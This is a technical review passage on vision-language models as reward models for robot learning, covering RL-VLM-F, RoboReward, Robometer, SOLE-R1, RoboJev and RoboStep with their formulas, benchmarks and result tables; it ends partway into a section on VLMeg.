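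The policy experiments used *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to copy demonstrations, and gave more weight to steps where the TOPReward score rose. This weighted version beat ordinary cloning on all six real tasks with a small robot arm. The task score for placing a doll in a box, for example, rose from 7 out of 10 to 10. Each task had only ten trials. The experiments also didn't use reinforcement learning, so they don't show what would happen if a policy could search for behaviour that raises the TOPReward score.

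Scores from an untrained model can also make cloning worse. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), weighting by progress scores from an untrained Qwen3-VL raised the success rate from 8% to 95% for pulling a tissue from a box, but cut it from 47% to 18% for opening a drawer. Each figure comes from 60 trials on a real robot. After the researchers fine-tuned the scorer, success rates improved on all four tasks.

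### Choosing the better of two images

Zhang and colleagues note that models usually compare alternatives more reliably than they assign absolute scores. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) builds a reward entirely from such comparisons. It draws two images at random from the agent's past attempts and prompts a VLM to describe how well each one achieves the goal. A second prompt includes that description and requests a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if the model detects no difference.

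A separate neural network, r, then learns to give a single image a reward that agrees with these choices. The Bradley-Terry model turns the rewards of images A and B into the probability of preferring B:

P(B over A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The loss for a pair is −log P(the image that the VLM chose), averaged over all pairs. If r(A) = 0.2 and r(B) = 1.2, the probability of preferring B is 0.73. If the VLM chooses B, the loss is 0.31. If it chooses A, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two rewards towards each other and eventually reverses their order. Over thousands of pairs, the network has to find a reward scale that agrees with most of the VLM's choices.

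The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward would not change the loss. The learned scale therefore has no natural zero and no point that marks success. If the task is to open a drawer and both images show it shut, the preferred image still shows a failure.

Training alternates between the policy and the reward network. The policy acts and improves using the current rewards. At regular intervals, the VLM labels a new batch of pairs, the network trains on all the labels so far, and the method recalculates the reward of every stored step. The VLM doesn't have to score every step, so its slowness matters much less. The new pairs come from the policy's recent behaviour, including any new kinds of mistake.

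The "no preference" option means the VLM doesn't have to guess. Early in training, most pairs show two equally unsuccessful states, and forcing a choice between them would add noise. RL-VLM-F discards the pairs that the VLM labels "no preference". Wang and colleagues compared the labels with the simulator's true task progress. As the two images differed more, accuracy generally rose and "no preference" became rarer. Correct labels outnumbered wrong ones on every task.

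They tested the method on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, folding cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling. It outperformed rewards based on CLIP and similar models on all seven. On six, it matched or beat the same procedure trained with perfect labels from the simulator. It also beat a version in which the VLM gave each image a score from 0 to 1. On the drawer task, that version's reward stayed at zero throughout a successful demonstration, probably because the VLM had scored most of the training images 0 and the network learned to do the same. Comparisons avoid this problem because one failed attempt can still be closer to success than another.

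The learned reward was still noisy, with many small dips during a successful episode. The VLM's task was also easier than it would be on a real robot, because the researchers made the arm transparent in the three robot-arm tasks so that the VLM could focus on the object. The policies learned from the simulator's state rather than from images. For cloth folding, the researchers used GPT-4V because the Gemini model they used for the other tasks labelled it badly.

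### Ratings and longer rankings

A comparison contains little information, and discarding undecided pairs wastes queries. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate one image or short segment at a time, for example as bad, average or good. They sum the reward network's predictions over the segment, rescale the sum to between 0 and 1, and train the network to place it in the band for its rating. Bad ratings dominate early on, so each training batch includes examples of every rating. A loss based on absolute error limits the effect of wrong ratings. With the same number of queries, this method did about as well as RL-VLM-F on opening a drawer and far better on household tasks in the ALFRED simulator, where 1,500 queries covered 20 tasks. Four rating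 levels worked worse than two or three, probably because the VLM used them inconsistently.

Another way to get more from each query is to have the VLM rank several images at once. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, did this with GPT-5.6 Luna, with its reasoning switched off. They fitted the reward with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining image and is identical to Bradley-Terry when there are only two. Each method trained five policies per task in Meta-World. The table gives average success rates, with an oracle baseline that doesn't depend on a VLM's judgement:

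| Feedback | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F (pairs, two queries each) | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Pairs, one query each | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of four images | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Oracle | 86% | 100% | 88% |

There were too few runs, and their results varied too much, for the differences between the kinds of VLM feedback to favour any of them. The gap between VLM feedback and the oracle on the door and button tasks is much larger than these differences. All the methods trained for the same 100,000 steps, so the gap is due to the learned rewards, not the length of training.

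The tasks were also favourable to the VLMs. Katkuri and colleagues again made the robot transparent, and they had to try several tasks and camera positions because the VLMs struggled with complex scenes, especially grasping. In a preliminary test of their setup, Qwen3-VL-8B produced no successful policies on a simple reaching task, although TOPReward got its best progress curves on ManiRewardBench with the same model.

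## Training reward models on robot video

A general VLM can describe the scene in a robot video accurately and still misjudge the attempt. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained partly on robot data. In the video, a robot arm failed to grasp a drawer's handle and left the drawer shut, but the model graded the attempt 5 out of 5. Asked for a description, it got the scene right, including a can labelled "Green Beans", but also wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and dragged the box along. Fine-tuning a VLM on robot videos with correct scores should make such mistakes rarer. It can also turn a small open model into a judge that needs little enough compute to be queried throughout training.

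Scores for robot videos are hard to get. Open X-Embodiment holds about a million recordings, but they are demonstrations in which the robot completes the task, so a model trained on them unaltered would get almost no examples of failure. People can score videos by hand, or mark the moment of success or the end of each stage. A survey by Zhang and colleagues notes that human labels capture details that are hard to infer automatically, such as whether a grasp is stable, but that dense labelling is costly and subjective, especially for long tasks. Most models in this section therefore get many of their labels automatically.

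### Elapsed time as a label

The cheapest label for a successful recording is the fraction of it that has gone by. Frame t of a recording with T frames gets the progress label

p_t = t/T

This works if the robot advances at a steady rate and the recording stops when the task is done. Suppose instead that a person steering a robot arm to put a cup in an open drawer pauses, drops the cup and succeeds on the second try. The last column is a rough guess at the true progress.

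| Time | What the frame shows | Label t/T | True progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | The gripper has just grasped the cup | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 8 s | The gripper still holds the cup in the same place | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| 10 s | The cup is on its way to the drawer | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 11 s | The cup has fallen back onto the table | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 16 s | The gripper has grasped the cup again | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| 20 s | The cup is in the drawer | 1.00 | 1.0 |

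The frames at 4, 8 and 16 seconds look almost the same, but their labels are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. A model given one image at a time can only predict a value somewhere in between. If it is also given the preceding frames, it can reduce its error by tracking elapsed time, without learning anything about cups. If the reward is the rise in predicted progress, a model that reproduced these labels would give a reward of 0.20 for the pause and 0.05 for dropping the cup.

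Some of this noise averages out over thousands of recordings, because a cup in a drawer usually appears later than a cup on a table. But a policy in training drops things, stalls and retries far more often than a skilled demonstrator. The label also makes no sense for a failed attempt, because it would still rise to 1. Even successful recordings need care, because operators often keep recording after the task is done. For *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) checked ten recordings from each of their data sources to find where the task ended.

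### Manufactured failures

Lee and colleagues used two methods to make examples of failure from videos of success, without filming anything new. The first pairs a video with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and as a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans instructions that the robot would have fulfilled to different degrees, a small language model writes them out, and GPT-5 mini checks the results. The second method cuts the video short, so that the robot appears to stop partway through the original instruction.

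Every example gets a grade for how the attempt ends:

- 1: nothing relevant to the goal has changed;
- 2: there is a small but insufficient change;
- 3: there is good progress, but the result violates a major requirement or several smaller ones;
- 4: the result misses a single minor requirement;
- 5: the result meets every requirement.

Lee and colleagues chose this scale after a simulator comparison in which policies learned faster from graded progress than from a learned yes-or-no reward. The scale is unclear about wrong-object failures, because the prompt for checking the labels lists handling the wrong object as an example of grade 1 and "wrong object identity" as an example of grade 3.

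The data also include RoboArena, a set of real policy trials that people scored from 0 to 100. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL on a total of 45,072 training examples to produce RoboReward-4B and RoboReward-8B. Luo and colleagues later used the 8B model as a training reward in *CriticHack*.

Rewinding video is a third way to create examples of failure. An earlier reward model, ReWiND, learned from demonstrations that run forwards and then backwards, with progress labels that rise and then fall. Eight frames might run 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2. A rewound video of a robot picking up a cup ends with the cup back on the table, which gives the model an example of lost progress from a recording that contained none. This imitates an accident imperfectly, because a cup lowered in reverse doesn't fall, roll or break. Zhang and colleagues warn that synthetic failures need to be physically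 plausible, or they may introduce artefacts that a policy can exploit.

Liang and colleagues trained ReWiND's small network on their own much larger dataset and tested it on robots and scenes it had not seen. Its scores ranked failed, partial and successful attempts at the same task no better than chance. A scaled-up version did no better, which suggests that rewinding is little use on unfamiliar robots unless the network is built on a pretrained VLM.

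### The RoboReward benchmark

To compare models, Lee and colleagues built RoboRewardBench from 2,831 test examples, each of which a person had checked. The measure is *mean absolute error* (MAE), the average distance between the predicted grade and the correct one:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |predicted grade − correct grade|

If all five grades were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an MAE of 1.2. These are some of the 22 models they tested, with the human-scored RoboArena trials shown separately:

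| Model | Overall MAE | MAE on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B cut its error by 0.227 overall but by only 0.079 on RoboArena, where the failures are real. The manufactured failures seem to explain most of this difference. When Lee and colleagues trained the 4B model without them, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena stayed about the same (0.797 without them, 0.806 with them). They conclude that manufactured failures help the model cover more robots and scenes, which RoboArena cannot test because it has only one type of robot. The model may also simply have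 learned to recognise swapped instructions and clipped videos, since the rest of the benchmark contains the same kinds of example.

The averages combine datasets with very different errors. RoboReward-8B's error was 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of two arms handling a towel. The general models all date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Does a more accurate grade train a better policy?

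Lee and colleagues tested whether more accurate reward models produce better policies on three simulated tasks. They saved a reward model at several points during its fine-tuning, measured each version's accuracy on held-out videos, and trained policies with each one. The correlation between reward accuracy and policy success was 0.83. This is good evidence that training one reward model further on one set of tasks improves the resulting policies. It is weaker evidence that accuracy can guide the choice between different reward models for a new robot.

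MAE can also be the same for harmless and dangerous errors. Suppose two models grade ten failed attempts that all deserve a 1. One model gives four of them a 2, and the other gives one of them a 5. Both have an MAE of 0.4, but only the second rewards the policy fully for a failure.

On a real arm, Lee and colleagues started from a *diffusion policy*, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Their training algorithm, DSRL, improves such a policy by learning which starting noise to feed it. They compared three rewards, each given once at the end of an episode, on two tasks, with 20 test trials per result:

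| Reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person judging success | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward-8B was clearly the more useful of the two models. It is less certain how much its results differed from those with the human reward, since the difference on the drawer task was only two trials.

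Gemini's scores were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Besides giving the shut drawer a 5, it gave a 2 to an attempt that opened the drawer, and its description of that video ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle. It also gave a 5 to an arm that was apparently still holding the monkey above the towel, and described the toy as already placed. In each case the model recognised the objects but missed the change that decided the outcome.

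### Robometer: learning from failures that nobody has scored

Robot laboratories produce many failed attempts. Judging how much progress a failed attempt made at each moment is hard, but judging that it went worse than a successful demonstration of the same task is much easier. Liang and colleagues built Robometer around this observation.

Robometer is a version of Qwen3-VL-4B with three small networks, or *heads*, that read its internal activations:

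- The *progress head* estimates progress at every frame. It spreads probability over ten levels between 0 and 1, and the estimate is the average of the levels, weighted by probability.
- The *success head* gives the probability, at every frame, that the task is complete.
- The *preference head* compares two videos and gives the probability that the first one fulfils the instruction better.

In training, the model receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. The equal length prevents it from using duration as a sign of quality. The total loss is the sum of three:

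L = L_prog + L_succ + L_pref

L_prog is the cross-entropy between the predicted distribution over the ten levels and the target distribution, averaged over the frames. For demonstrations, the target is t/T, with its probability split between the two nearest levels. L_succ is the cross-entropy for a binary label that is 1 at the last frame of a success and 0 before it, with extra weight on the rarer label. L_pref is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the better video.

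Suppose video A is a demonstration of putting the cup in the drawer, and in video B a policy knocks the cup over. Nobody has scored B, so it contributes nothing to L_prog, but the pair still has a label because A is better. If the preference head gives A a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51, and raising the probability to 0.9 would cut the loss to 0.11. To raise it, the network has to represent the difference between a cup in a drawer and a cup on its side. The progress head uses the same network, so its estimates can improve too, although the comparison provides no target value for B. In RL-VLM-F, by contrast, the reward's scale comes only from comparisons.

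Liang and colleagues also make pairs that don't require recordings of failures. Some combine videos of two different tasks, with progress fixed at 0 for the video that doesn't match the instruction. Others combine a demonstration with a rewound version of itself. The training set, RBM-1M, has over a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot, including real and simulated failures.

They used 976 new recordings from three universities to test the effect of each ingredient. VOC here is the ordinary correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos. Kendall's τ measures how well final scores rank failed, partial and successful attempts. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so τ averages 0 for random scores.

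| Training | VOC | Kendall's τ | Average final score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The model trained only on progress labels follows successful videos almost perfectly but gives failures nearly the same final score as successes. VOC doesn't reveal this problem and hardly changes as the other two measures improve. RoboReward-8B had a τ of 0.47 on the same test. A version of Robometer trained on RoboReward's data reached 0.55, so both the method and the larger dataset contributed to the improvement. Even the full model's scores for successes and failures differ by only 0.32 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

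### Robometer as a reward

Liang and colleagues again used DSRL for online learning on a real arm, starting from π₀, a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which is a robot policy built on a VLM. Robometer provided both the dense reward and success detection, so people only had to reset the scene. On a one-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes with Robometer, compared with 55% with RoboReward-4B. On a two-stage task, where the reward model also triggered the move to the next stage, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

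Liang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to cases where the robot picked up the wrong object. RoboReward often gave these its highest grade, which ended the episode early and rewarded the mistake. They used the 4B version of RoboReward because it did better in their own ranking test, although the 8B version is more accurate on RoboRewardBench.

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings. Here the recordings mixed expert and clumsy demonstrations on the SO-101, a small arm that does not appear in RBM-1M. On two tasks, policies trained with Robometer's scores succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as those trained with the better of two alternatives, RoboReward and a sparse reward. Robometer worked best with a low discount factor of 0.9. A dense reward makes this possible because it gives feedback on early movements before the episode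 ends.

Robometer still judges robot behavior from images alone, so it cannot detect contact forces or a loose grip until they have a visible effect. Liang and colleagues also expect it to miss kinds of failure that are rare in its training data.

### Stages and completed steps

Another way to repair the time label is to tie it to events. SARM, a reward model for long manipulation tasks, uses progress labels that rise steadily from one stage boundary to the next. If the cup task had a boundary at the moment of grasping, that moment would get the same label in every recording, however long the robot had waited beforehand. A pause within a stage would still count as progress. The method also requires people to define the stages and mark their boundaries.

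Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress*, use a similar label for household tasks with many steps. If k of n steps are complete, and the next one runs from time a to time b, progress at time t is

p_t = 100 × (k/n + (1/n) × (t − a)/(b − a))

Each step counts equally toward progress, so halfway through the third of four steps, progress is 62.5 out of 100, even if the first two steps took nearly all the time. Some videos are also paired with misleading instructions that match the first few steps and then diverge. If only the first two of four steps match, progress stops at 50.

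R²VLM keeps a written record of the steps in the task and which of them are complete. Every few seconds it uses a short clip and the previous record to update the record and give a new progress percentage. The record lets it distinguish the second cup from the first when both look the same, and each update takes the same time however long the video gets. On simulated household tasks, its average error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 18.4 for GPT-5. On videos of real people, it was 19.3, compared with 25.0. The test labels follow the same step-counting rule as R²VLM's training labels, which gives it an advantage over models that had to infer the rule.

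The experiments also compare elapsed time and step counting as training signals. A simple household agent completed 2.4% of its tasks in familiar rooms. With an extra training signal based on elapsed time, it completed 2.1%, and with R²VLM's estimates it completed 3.4%. Step counting did better, though all three rates are very low. In a separate reinforcement-learning test on tasks of two to five steps, rewards from R²VLM raised task completion from 42% to 50%, while a sparse reward for finished steps left it at 42%.

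### Three separate reward models

*Large Reward Models* also uses elapsed time as the label, and tests which kind of output makes the best reward. It fine-tunes Qwen3-VL-8B into three models, using frames from 24 data sources. The first compares two frames and returns +1 or −1, depending on whether the later one is closer to the goal. The second returns progress in steps of 0.1, and the third returns 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. VLAC and Robo-Dopamine extend the comparison approach by training on changes between images.

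Fine-tuning raised the progress model's exact agreement with the time labels only from 13.1% to 13.9%. Guessing evenly among the eleven values would give about 9%. Agreement to within 0.2 rose from 42% to 51%. Part of the remaining error probably comes from the labels, since a single frame often doesn't show how much of the recording has passed.

They then used each model to refine a VLA on simulated tasks it had not been trained on. The starting policy succeeded 55.6% of the time. Training raised this to 58.9% with the progress reward, 57.0% with the completion reward and 56.6% with the comparison reward, while the simulator's reward gave 60.7%. Training on the sum of the three learned rewards gave 55.3%, worse than any of them alone. In the same setting, Robometer reached 57.4%, while RoboReward-8B fell below the starting policy, at 53.4%. Each figure comes from a single trained policy,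 so the small differences don't establish a ranking. The results do show that a reward that worked well in one laboratory may add little in another.

The real-robot results come from copying selected attempts rather than from reinforcement learning. The researchers recorded 60 attempts per task, scored them, repeated the high-scoring ones in the training data and dropped the low-scoring ones. Each new policy then had 60 test trials:

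| Task | Starting policy | Selected by untrained Qwen3-VL | Selected by the fine-tuned progress model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The main benefit of fine-tuning was consistency, since the untrained model's scores made two of the four policies worse.

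### Reasoning before each score

The real arms that learned by trial and error in the experiments above started with a policy that already had some ability. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, in which the robot starts with random actions and the reward model is its only source of feedback, with no demonstrations, success labels or sensors that report the true outcome.

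At each step, SOLE-R1 receives the goal, the first frame, several recent frames and its previous estimate. It briefly describes what has changed and what remains to be done, then outputs a progress score between −100 and 100. The reward is this score, scaled and clipped.

Its training labels depend less on time than those of the other models. In simulation, Schroeder and colleagues inserted random actions into demonstrations and measured progress from two distances:

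y_t = (1 − β) × (distance from gripper to object) + β × (distance from object to goal)

They inverted this quantity and rescaled it for each episode, so measured progress drops when the cup falls. For real videos, they had to use elapsed time as the measure of progress, with some segments reversed. They first trained the model with supervised learning on written explanations and scores, then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate scores. The reinforcement learning was necessary because the score is only a small part of each written answer, so supervised training gives it little weight.

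Policies trained with rewards from SOLE-R1 succeeded at least half the time on 24 of 40 tasks, which spanned four simulators and a real arm. Policies trained with rewards from GPT-5 reached that rate on 7 tasks, and those trained with rewards from Gemini on 5. Robometer, RoboReward and the other reward models that score without reasoning produced almost no success outside Meta-World. Robometer did well with π₀ but failed here, possibly because random behaviour looks very different from the near-misses of a trained policy.

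Schroeder and colleagues also compared the highest progress score each model gave with the highest true reward the policy achieved. Policies trained with GPT-5 or Gemini often got high scores with little true success, because they had found ways to raise the score without doing the task. SOLE-R1's failures more often came from scores that were too flat or noisy to learn from. Training it without written reasoning made the scores flatter, and training it only on expert videos led to many more cases of a high score without success. Even the full model sometimes gave a moderate score when an object was only close to its goal, or missed a brief event.

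### Calibrated success judgements

A yes-or-no judge is more useful if its confidence can be trusted. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the attempts it gives an 80% chance of success do succeed. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter VLM on 52,598 episodes to produce calibrated probabilities. The model receives ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other cameras. Like TOPReward, RoboJev uses the VLM's scores for possible next words, but it converts the scores for "true" and "false" into a probability with a softmax, the formula that Baumli and colleagues applied to cosine similarities.

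Chen set the temperature to 0.9 using validation episodes and added two offsets too small to matter. If the score for "true" exceeds the score for "false" by 2, the probability of "true" is 0.90, compared with 0.88 at a temperature of 1. About a fifth of the training labels came from other AI models, mainly GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, when both were confident and agreed.

Chen tested RoboJev on 268 new attempts by a robot familiar from training, the SO-101, and on 459 attempts from laboratories and robot set-ups that the robot training had left out. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, followed by ROC-AUC:

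| Model | Familiar robot | Unfamiliar laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2%, 0.993 | 78.2%, 0.890 |
| The same VLM before this training | 88.1%, 0.979 | 79.4%, 0.900 |
| GPT-6 Astra (four frames only) | 93.3%, 0.987 | 77.8%, 0.862 |
| Robometer-4B (whole video) | 67.7%, 0.777 | 59.8%, 0.818 |

Fine-tuning substantially improved results on the familiar robot but not elsewhere. The original VLM did slightly better elsewhere, but the difference is within the margin of error. A penalty for giving answers too different from the original model's may have prevented a real decline, since a version trained without it had a ROC-AUC of only 0.847 in the unfamiliar laboratories.

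RoboJev was also less well calibrated in the unfamiliar laboratories. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was about 3 percentage points on the familiar robot and 15 in those laboratories, where its probabilities were often too low. A fixed threshold of 0.5 could therefore leave real successes unrewarded. Chen suggests choosing the threshold with labelled episodes from the new setting.

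The person labelling 200 recordings from public robot datasets could not tell from the video whether the robot had succeeded in 65 of them, and RoboJev's 93% accuracy on this set covers only the other 135. Chen has written the code to use RoboJev's answer as a reward at the end of an episode, but has not yet measured its effect on a policy.

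## What to ask the model during training, and when

SOLE-R1 estimates progress throughout an episode, while RoboJev gives one verdict at the end. Researchers disagree about which kind of question makes the better reward. Lee and colleagues found that policies learn faster from progress grades than from a VLM's yes-or-no answers. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) and *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argue that a VLM is better at confirming that a step or task is complete than at measuring how far it has advanced. Experiments support both views, but those experiments differ in much more than the kind of question put to the VLM.

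### The case for progress

Before building RoboReward, Lee and colleagues compared three kinds of reward on the Lift, Can and Square tasks from the simulated benchmark Robomimic. They used the simulator to label episodes with success or failure, with progress on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, or with progress in five levels. For each kind of reward, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL to predict the label from a video of the whole episode, then used its predictions to improve a diffusion policy that had already learned from demonstrations.

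Over three training runs per reward, the continuous and five-level progress rewards both worked nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal. The learned yes-or-no reward did much worse. RoboReward uses five levels because they worked about as well as the continuous scale and people can apply them more consistently.

However, the true success signal was also binary, and it worked very well. A binary reward therefore contained enough information for these policies, and the weak point was the VLM's prediction of success. One possible reason is that mistakes distort the reward more on a two-point scale. If the model mistakes a near miss for a success, a binary reward is 1 instead of 0, while a five-level grade may only be 5 instead of 4. All three rewards also arrived only at the end of the episode, so the experiment didn't test whether to query the model at every moment.

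Results from two other papers also favour graded rewards. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) tested RoboReward-8B on a simulated task, opening a microwave. The model's grades led to higher success than the environment's true success signal, but lower than every method that gave a reward at each step. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) trained π0.5, a pretrained VLA, in simulation. When objects started in random positions, training with a binary reward did not converge reliably, while a progress-aware reward led to faster learning and higher final success on every task.

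The choice of question can also make little difference. The progress and completion models from *Large Reward Models* led to success rates less than two percentage points apart. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the question, because the two models were built on the same VLM but training updated only the progress model's vision encoder.

### RoboStep's state machine

Before training, RoboStep uses GPT-5.5 to split the task into steps, write a dense reward program for each step, and describe what the completed step should look like. During training, the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B checks camera images to decide whether the current step is complete. If it is, RoboStep switches to the next step's reward program.

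Number the steps from 0 to K − 1, and let z be the current step, with z = K once the task is finished. The reward at time t is

r_t = D_z(t) + b_z e_t + P_t

D_z is the dense reward for the current step, b_z is a one-time bonus for completing it, and P_t contains safety terms that apply throughout. The indicator e_t is 1 if the system accepts the step as complete at time t, and 0 otherwise. The step number updates as z_{t+1} = z_t + e_t.

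The dense reward for step i is

D_i(t) = s_i · clip(γ_i φ_i(o_t) − φ_i(o_{t−1})) + M_i(o_t)

Here φ_i is computed from the simulator's state o and measures progress within the step, for example by the distance between gripper and handle. The clip function limits the size of the change, s_i scales it, and γ_i is a discount factor. M_i covers conditions that should stay true, such as keeping hold of an object.

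The system accepts a step only when χ_t and v_t are both 1, so e_t = χ_t v_t. In the main experiments, χ_t is 1 when a rule about the simulator's state has held for a set number of moments, and the system queries the VLM only then. The VLM sees the first image of the episode, the current image and sometimes recent ones, and answers "success", "failure" or "unknown". Only "success" sets v_t to 1. The policy also receives z as an input, so it can behave differently on each step.

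For example, a robot might open a drawer in three steps: reach the handle, grasp it, and pull. If the gripper starts, say, 200 mm from the handle, reaching progress is 1 − d/200, where d is its current distance from the handle in millimetres. Grasping progress is 1 when the fingers hold the handle and 0 otherwise, and pulling progress is the drawer's opening divided by 54 mm. For simplicity, the bonuses are 1, 1 and 2, the scale and discount factors are 1, clipping has no effect, and the other terms are zero.

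| Moment | Current step | What happens | Change in progress | VLM's answer | Bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reach | The gripper gets within 100 mm | 0.5 | No query | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Reach | The gripper arrives at the handle | 0.5 | Success | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Grasp | The fingers close on the handle, hidden by the arm | 1 | Unknown | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Grasp | The arm shifts and the fingers become visible | 0 | Success | 1 | 1 |
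| 5 | Pull | The drawer opens to 27 mm | 0.5 | No query | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | Pull | The drawer opens to 54 mm | 0.5 | Success | 2 | 2.5 |

The VLM's failure to recognize the grasp at moment 3 only delays the next step. Wrongly accepting a step does more harm. Suppose the system queried the VLM on a timer, and the VLM wrongly accepted the reaching step at moment 1. The robot would receive the bonus and the grasping program would take over. That program gives no reward until the fingers hold the handle, so no reward would guide the gripper across the last 100 mm.

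### RoboStep on 75 tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained policies from scratch on 50 Meta-World tasks, 19 tasks from the ManiSkill simulator and six from SoftGym, which simulates cloth, rope and water. The SoftGym figures are normalised performance scores, which can be negative, and the others are success rates.

| Reward | All 75 tasks | Cloth and rope (4 tasks) | Water (2 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
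| Benchmark's own reward | 67.0% | 50.0% | 73.0% |
| Only for finishing the task | 8.8% | 35.2% | 41.1% |
| Only for finishing each step | 11.8% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| SOLE-R1 | 11.8% | 22.0% | −23.9% |
| RoboReward | 8.1% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Progress model from *Large Reward Models* | 6.5% | 13.4% | 41.6% |
| TOPReward | 4.5% | 17.2% | −0.7% |
| Robometer | 4.4% | −0.2% | 18.6% |
| RoboStep, VLM confirms steps | 49.0% | 31.5% | 51.9% |
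| RoboStep, simulator rule confirms steps | 58.8% | 27.0% | 39.5% |

RoboStep reached 49.0%, compared with 11.8% for SOLE-R1, the best progress model. But RoboStep's step rewards come from programs that read positions, distances and contacts inside the simulator, while the progress models worked from images. A reward for finishing each step, without those programs, did no better than SOLE-R1.

The programs are also useful without any confirmation. On 18 of the tasks, Zhang and colleagues switched on every step's program at once and removed the bonuses. Policies that did not receive the step number averaged 40.2%. Activating the programs in order raised the average to 46.9%, and also giving the policy the step number raised it to 67.8%. A simulator rule, not a VLM, confirmed the steps in this test, so the gain came from the step structure.

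RoboStep had another advantage. If a policy's success rate in validation stayed below 50%, GPT-5.5 received diagnostics from training and revised the program, for up to five rounds, so the true success rate guided the reward's design. The printed program for inserting a peg also includes the simulator's success signal, with a weight of 0.05, although the paper says that GPT-5.5 does not use the benchmarks' success criteria. RoboStep's VLM was assisted by programs that read the simulator, while the other VLMs had only images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the VLM was used.

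The six tasks with soft materials provide better evidence for visual confirmation. It is hard to write a rule about particle positions that detects when a cloth is folded or water has reached a cup, and on these tasks the VLM's confirmations led to better policies than the simulator rules did. On cloth and rope, however, rewarding only task completion did slightly better than either version of RoboStep.

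### How reliable is the confirmation?

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of mistakes by replacing the VLM with an artificial judge on three Meta-World tasks. When the judge made no errors, policies succeeded 94.0% of the time. Success fell to 66.0% when the judge rejected 30% of completed steps, and to 21.8% when it instead accepted 30% of incomplete steps.

Real VLMs made the more harmful error far more often than that. On two of the tasks, Qwen3.5-9B accepted 80% and 83% of incomplete steps, and policies trained with it under the same query schedule succeeded 26% and 0% of the time. Four other Qwen models, with up to 32 billion parameters, accepted between 39% and 90%, and larger models were not consistently better.

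This test added a query every 64 steps to those triggered by the simulator. In the main comparison, the VLM received a query only after the simulator rule was satisfied, which probably screened out many of its mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues removed the rule and used only a timer, the best average on ten Meta-World tasks was 31.4%, compared with 92.2% when the simulator rule confirmed steps. A general VLM of this size therefore could not reliably judge robot steps without the simulator rule.

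A VLM's confirmations can still help a trained policy on a physical robot. Zhang and colleagues trained policies in simulated copies of four real scenes and moved them to a real arm, where the VLM periodically updated the step number. These policies had an average success rate of 25.0%, compared with 16.7% for policies without a step number. The policies did not learn on the real arm, so the experiment tested the VLM as a source of information for the policy, not as a reward.

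### VLMeg: making the question easier

VLMeg, by Liu and colleagues, also uses a VLM for confirmation, but queries it at most once per episode and gives it pictures for comparison.

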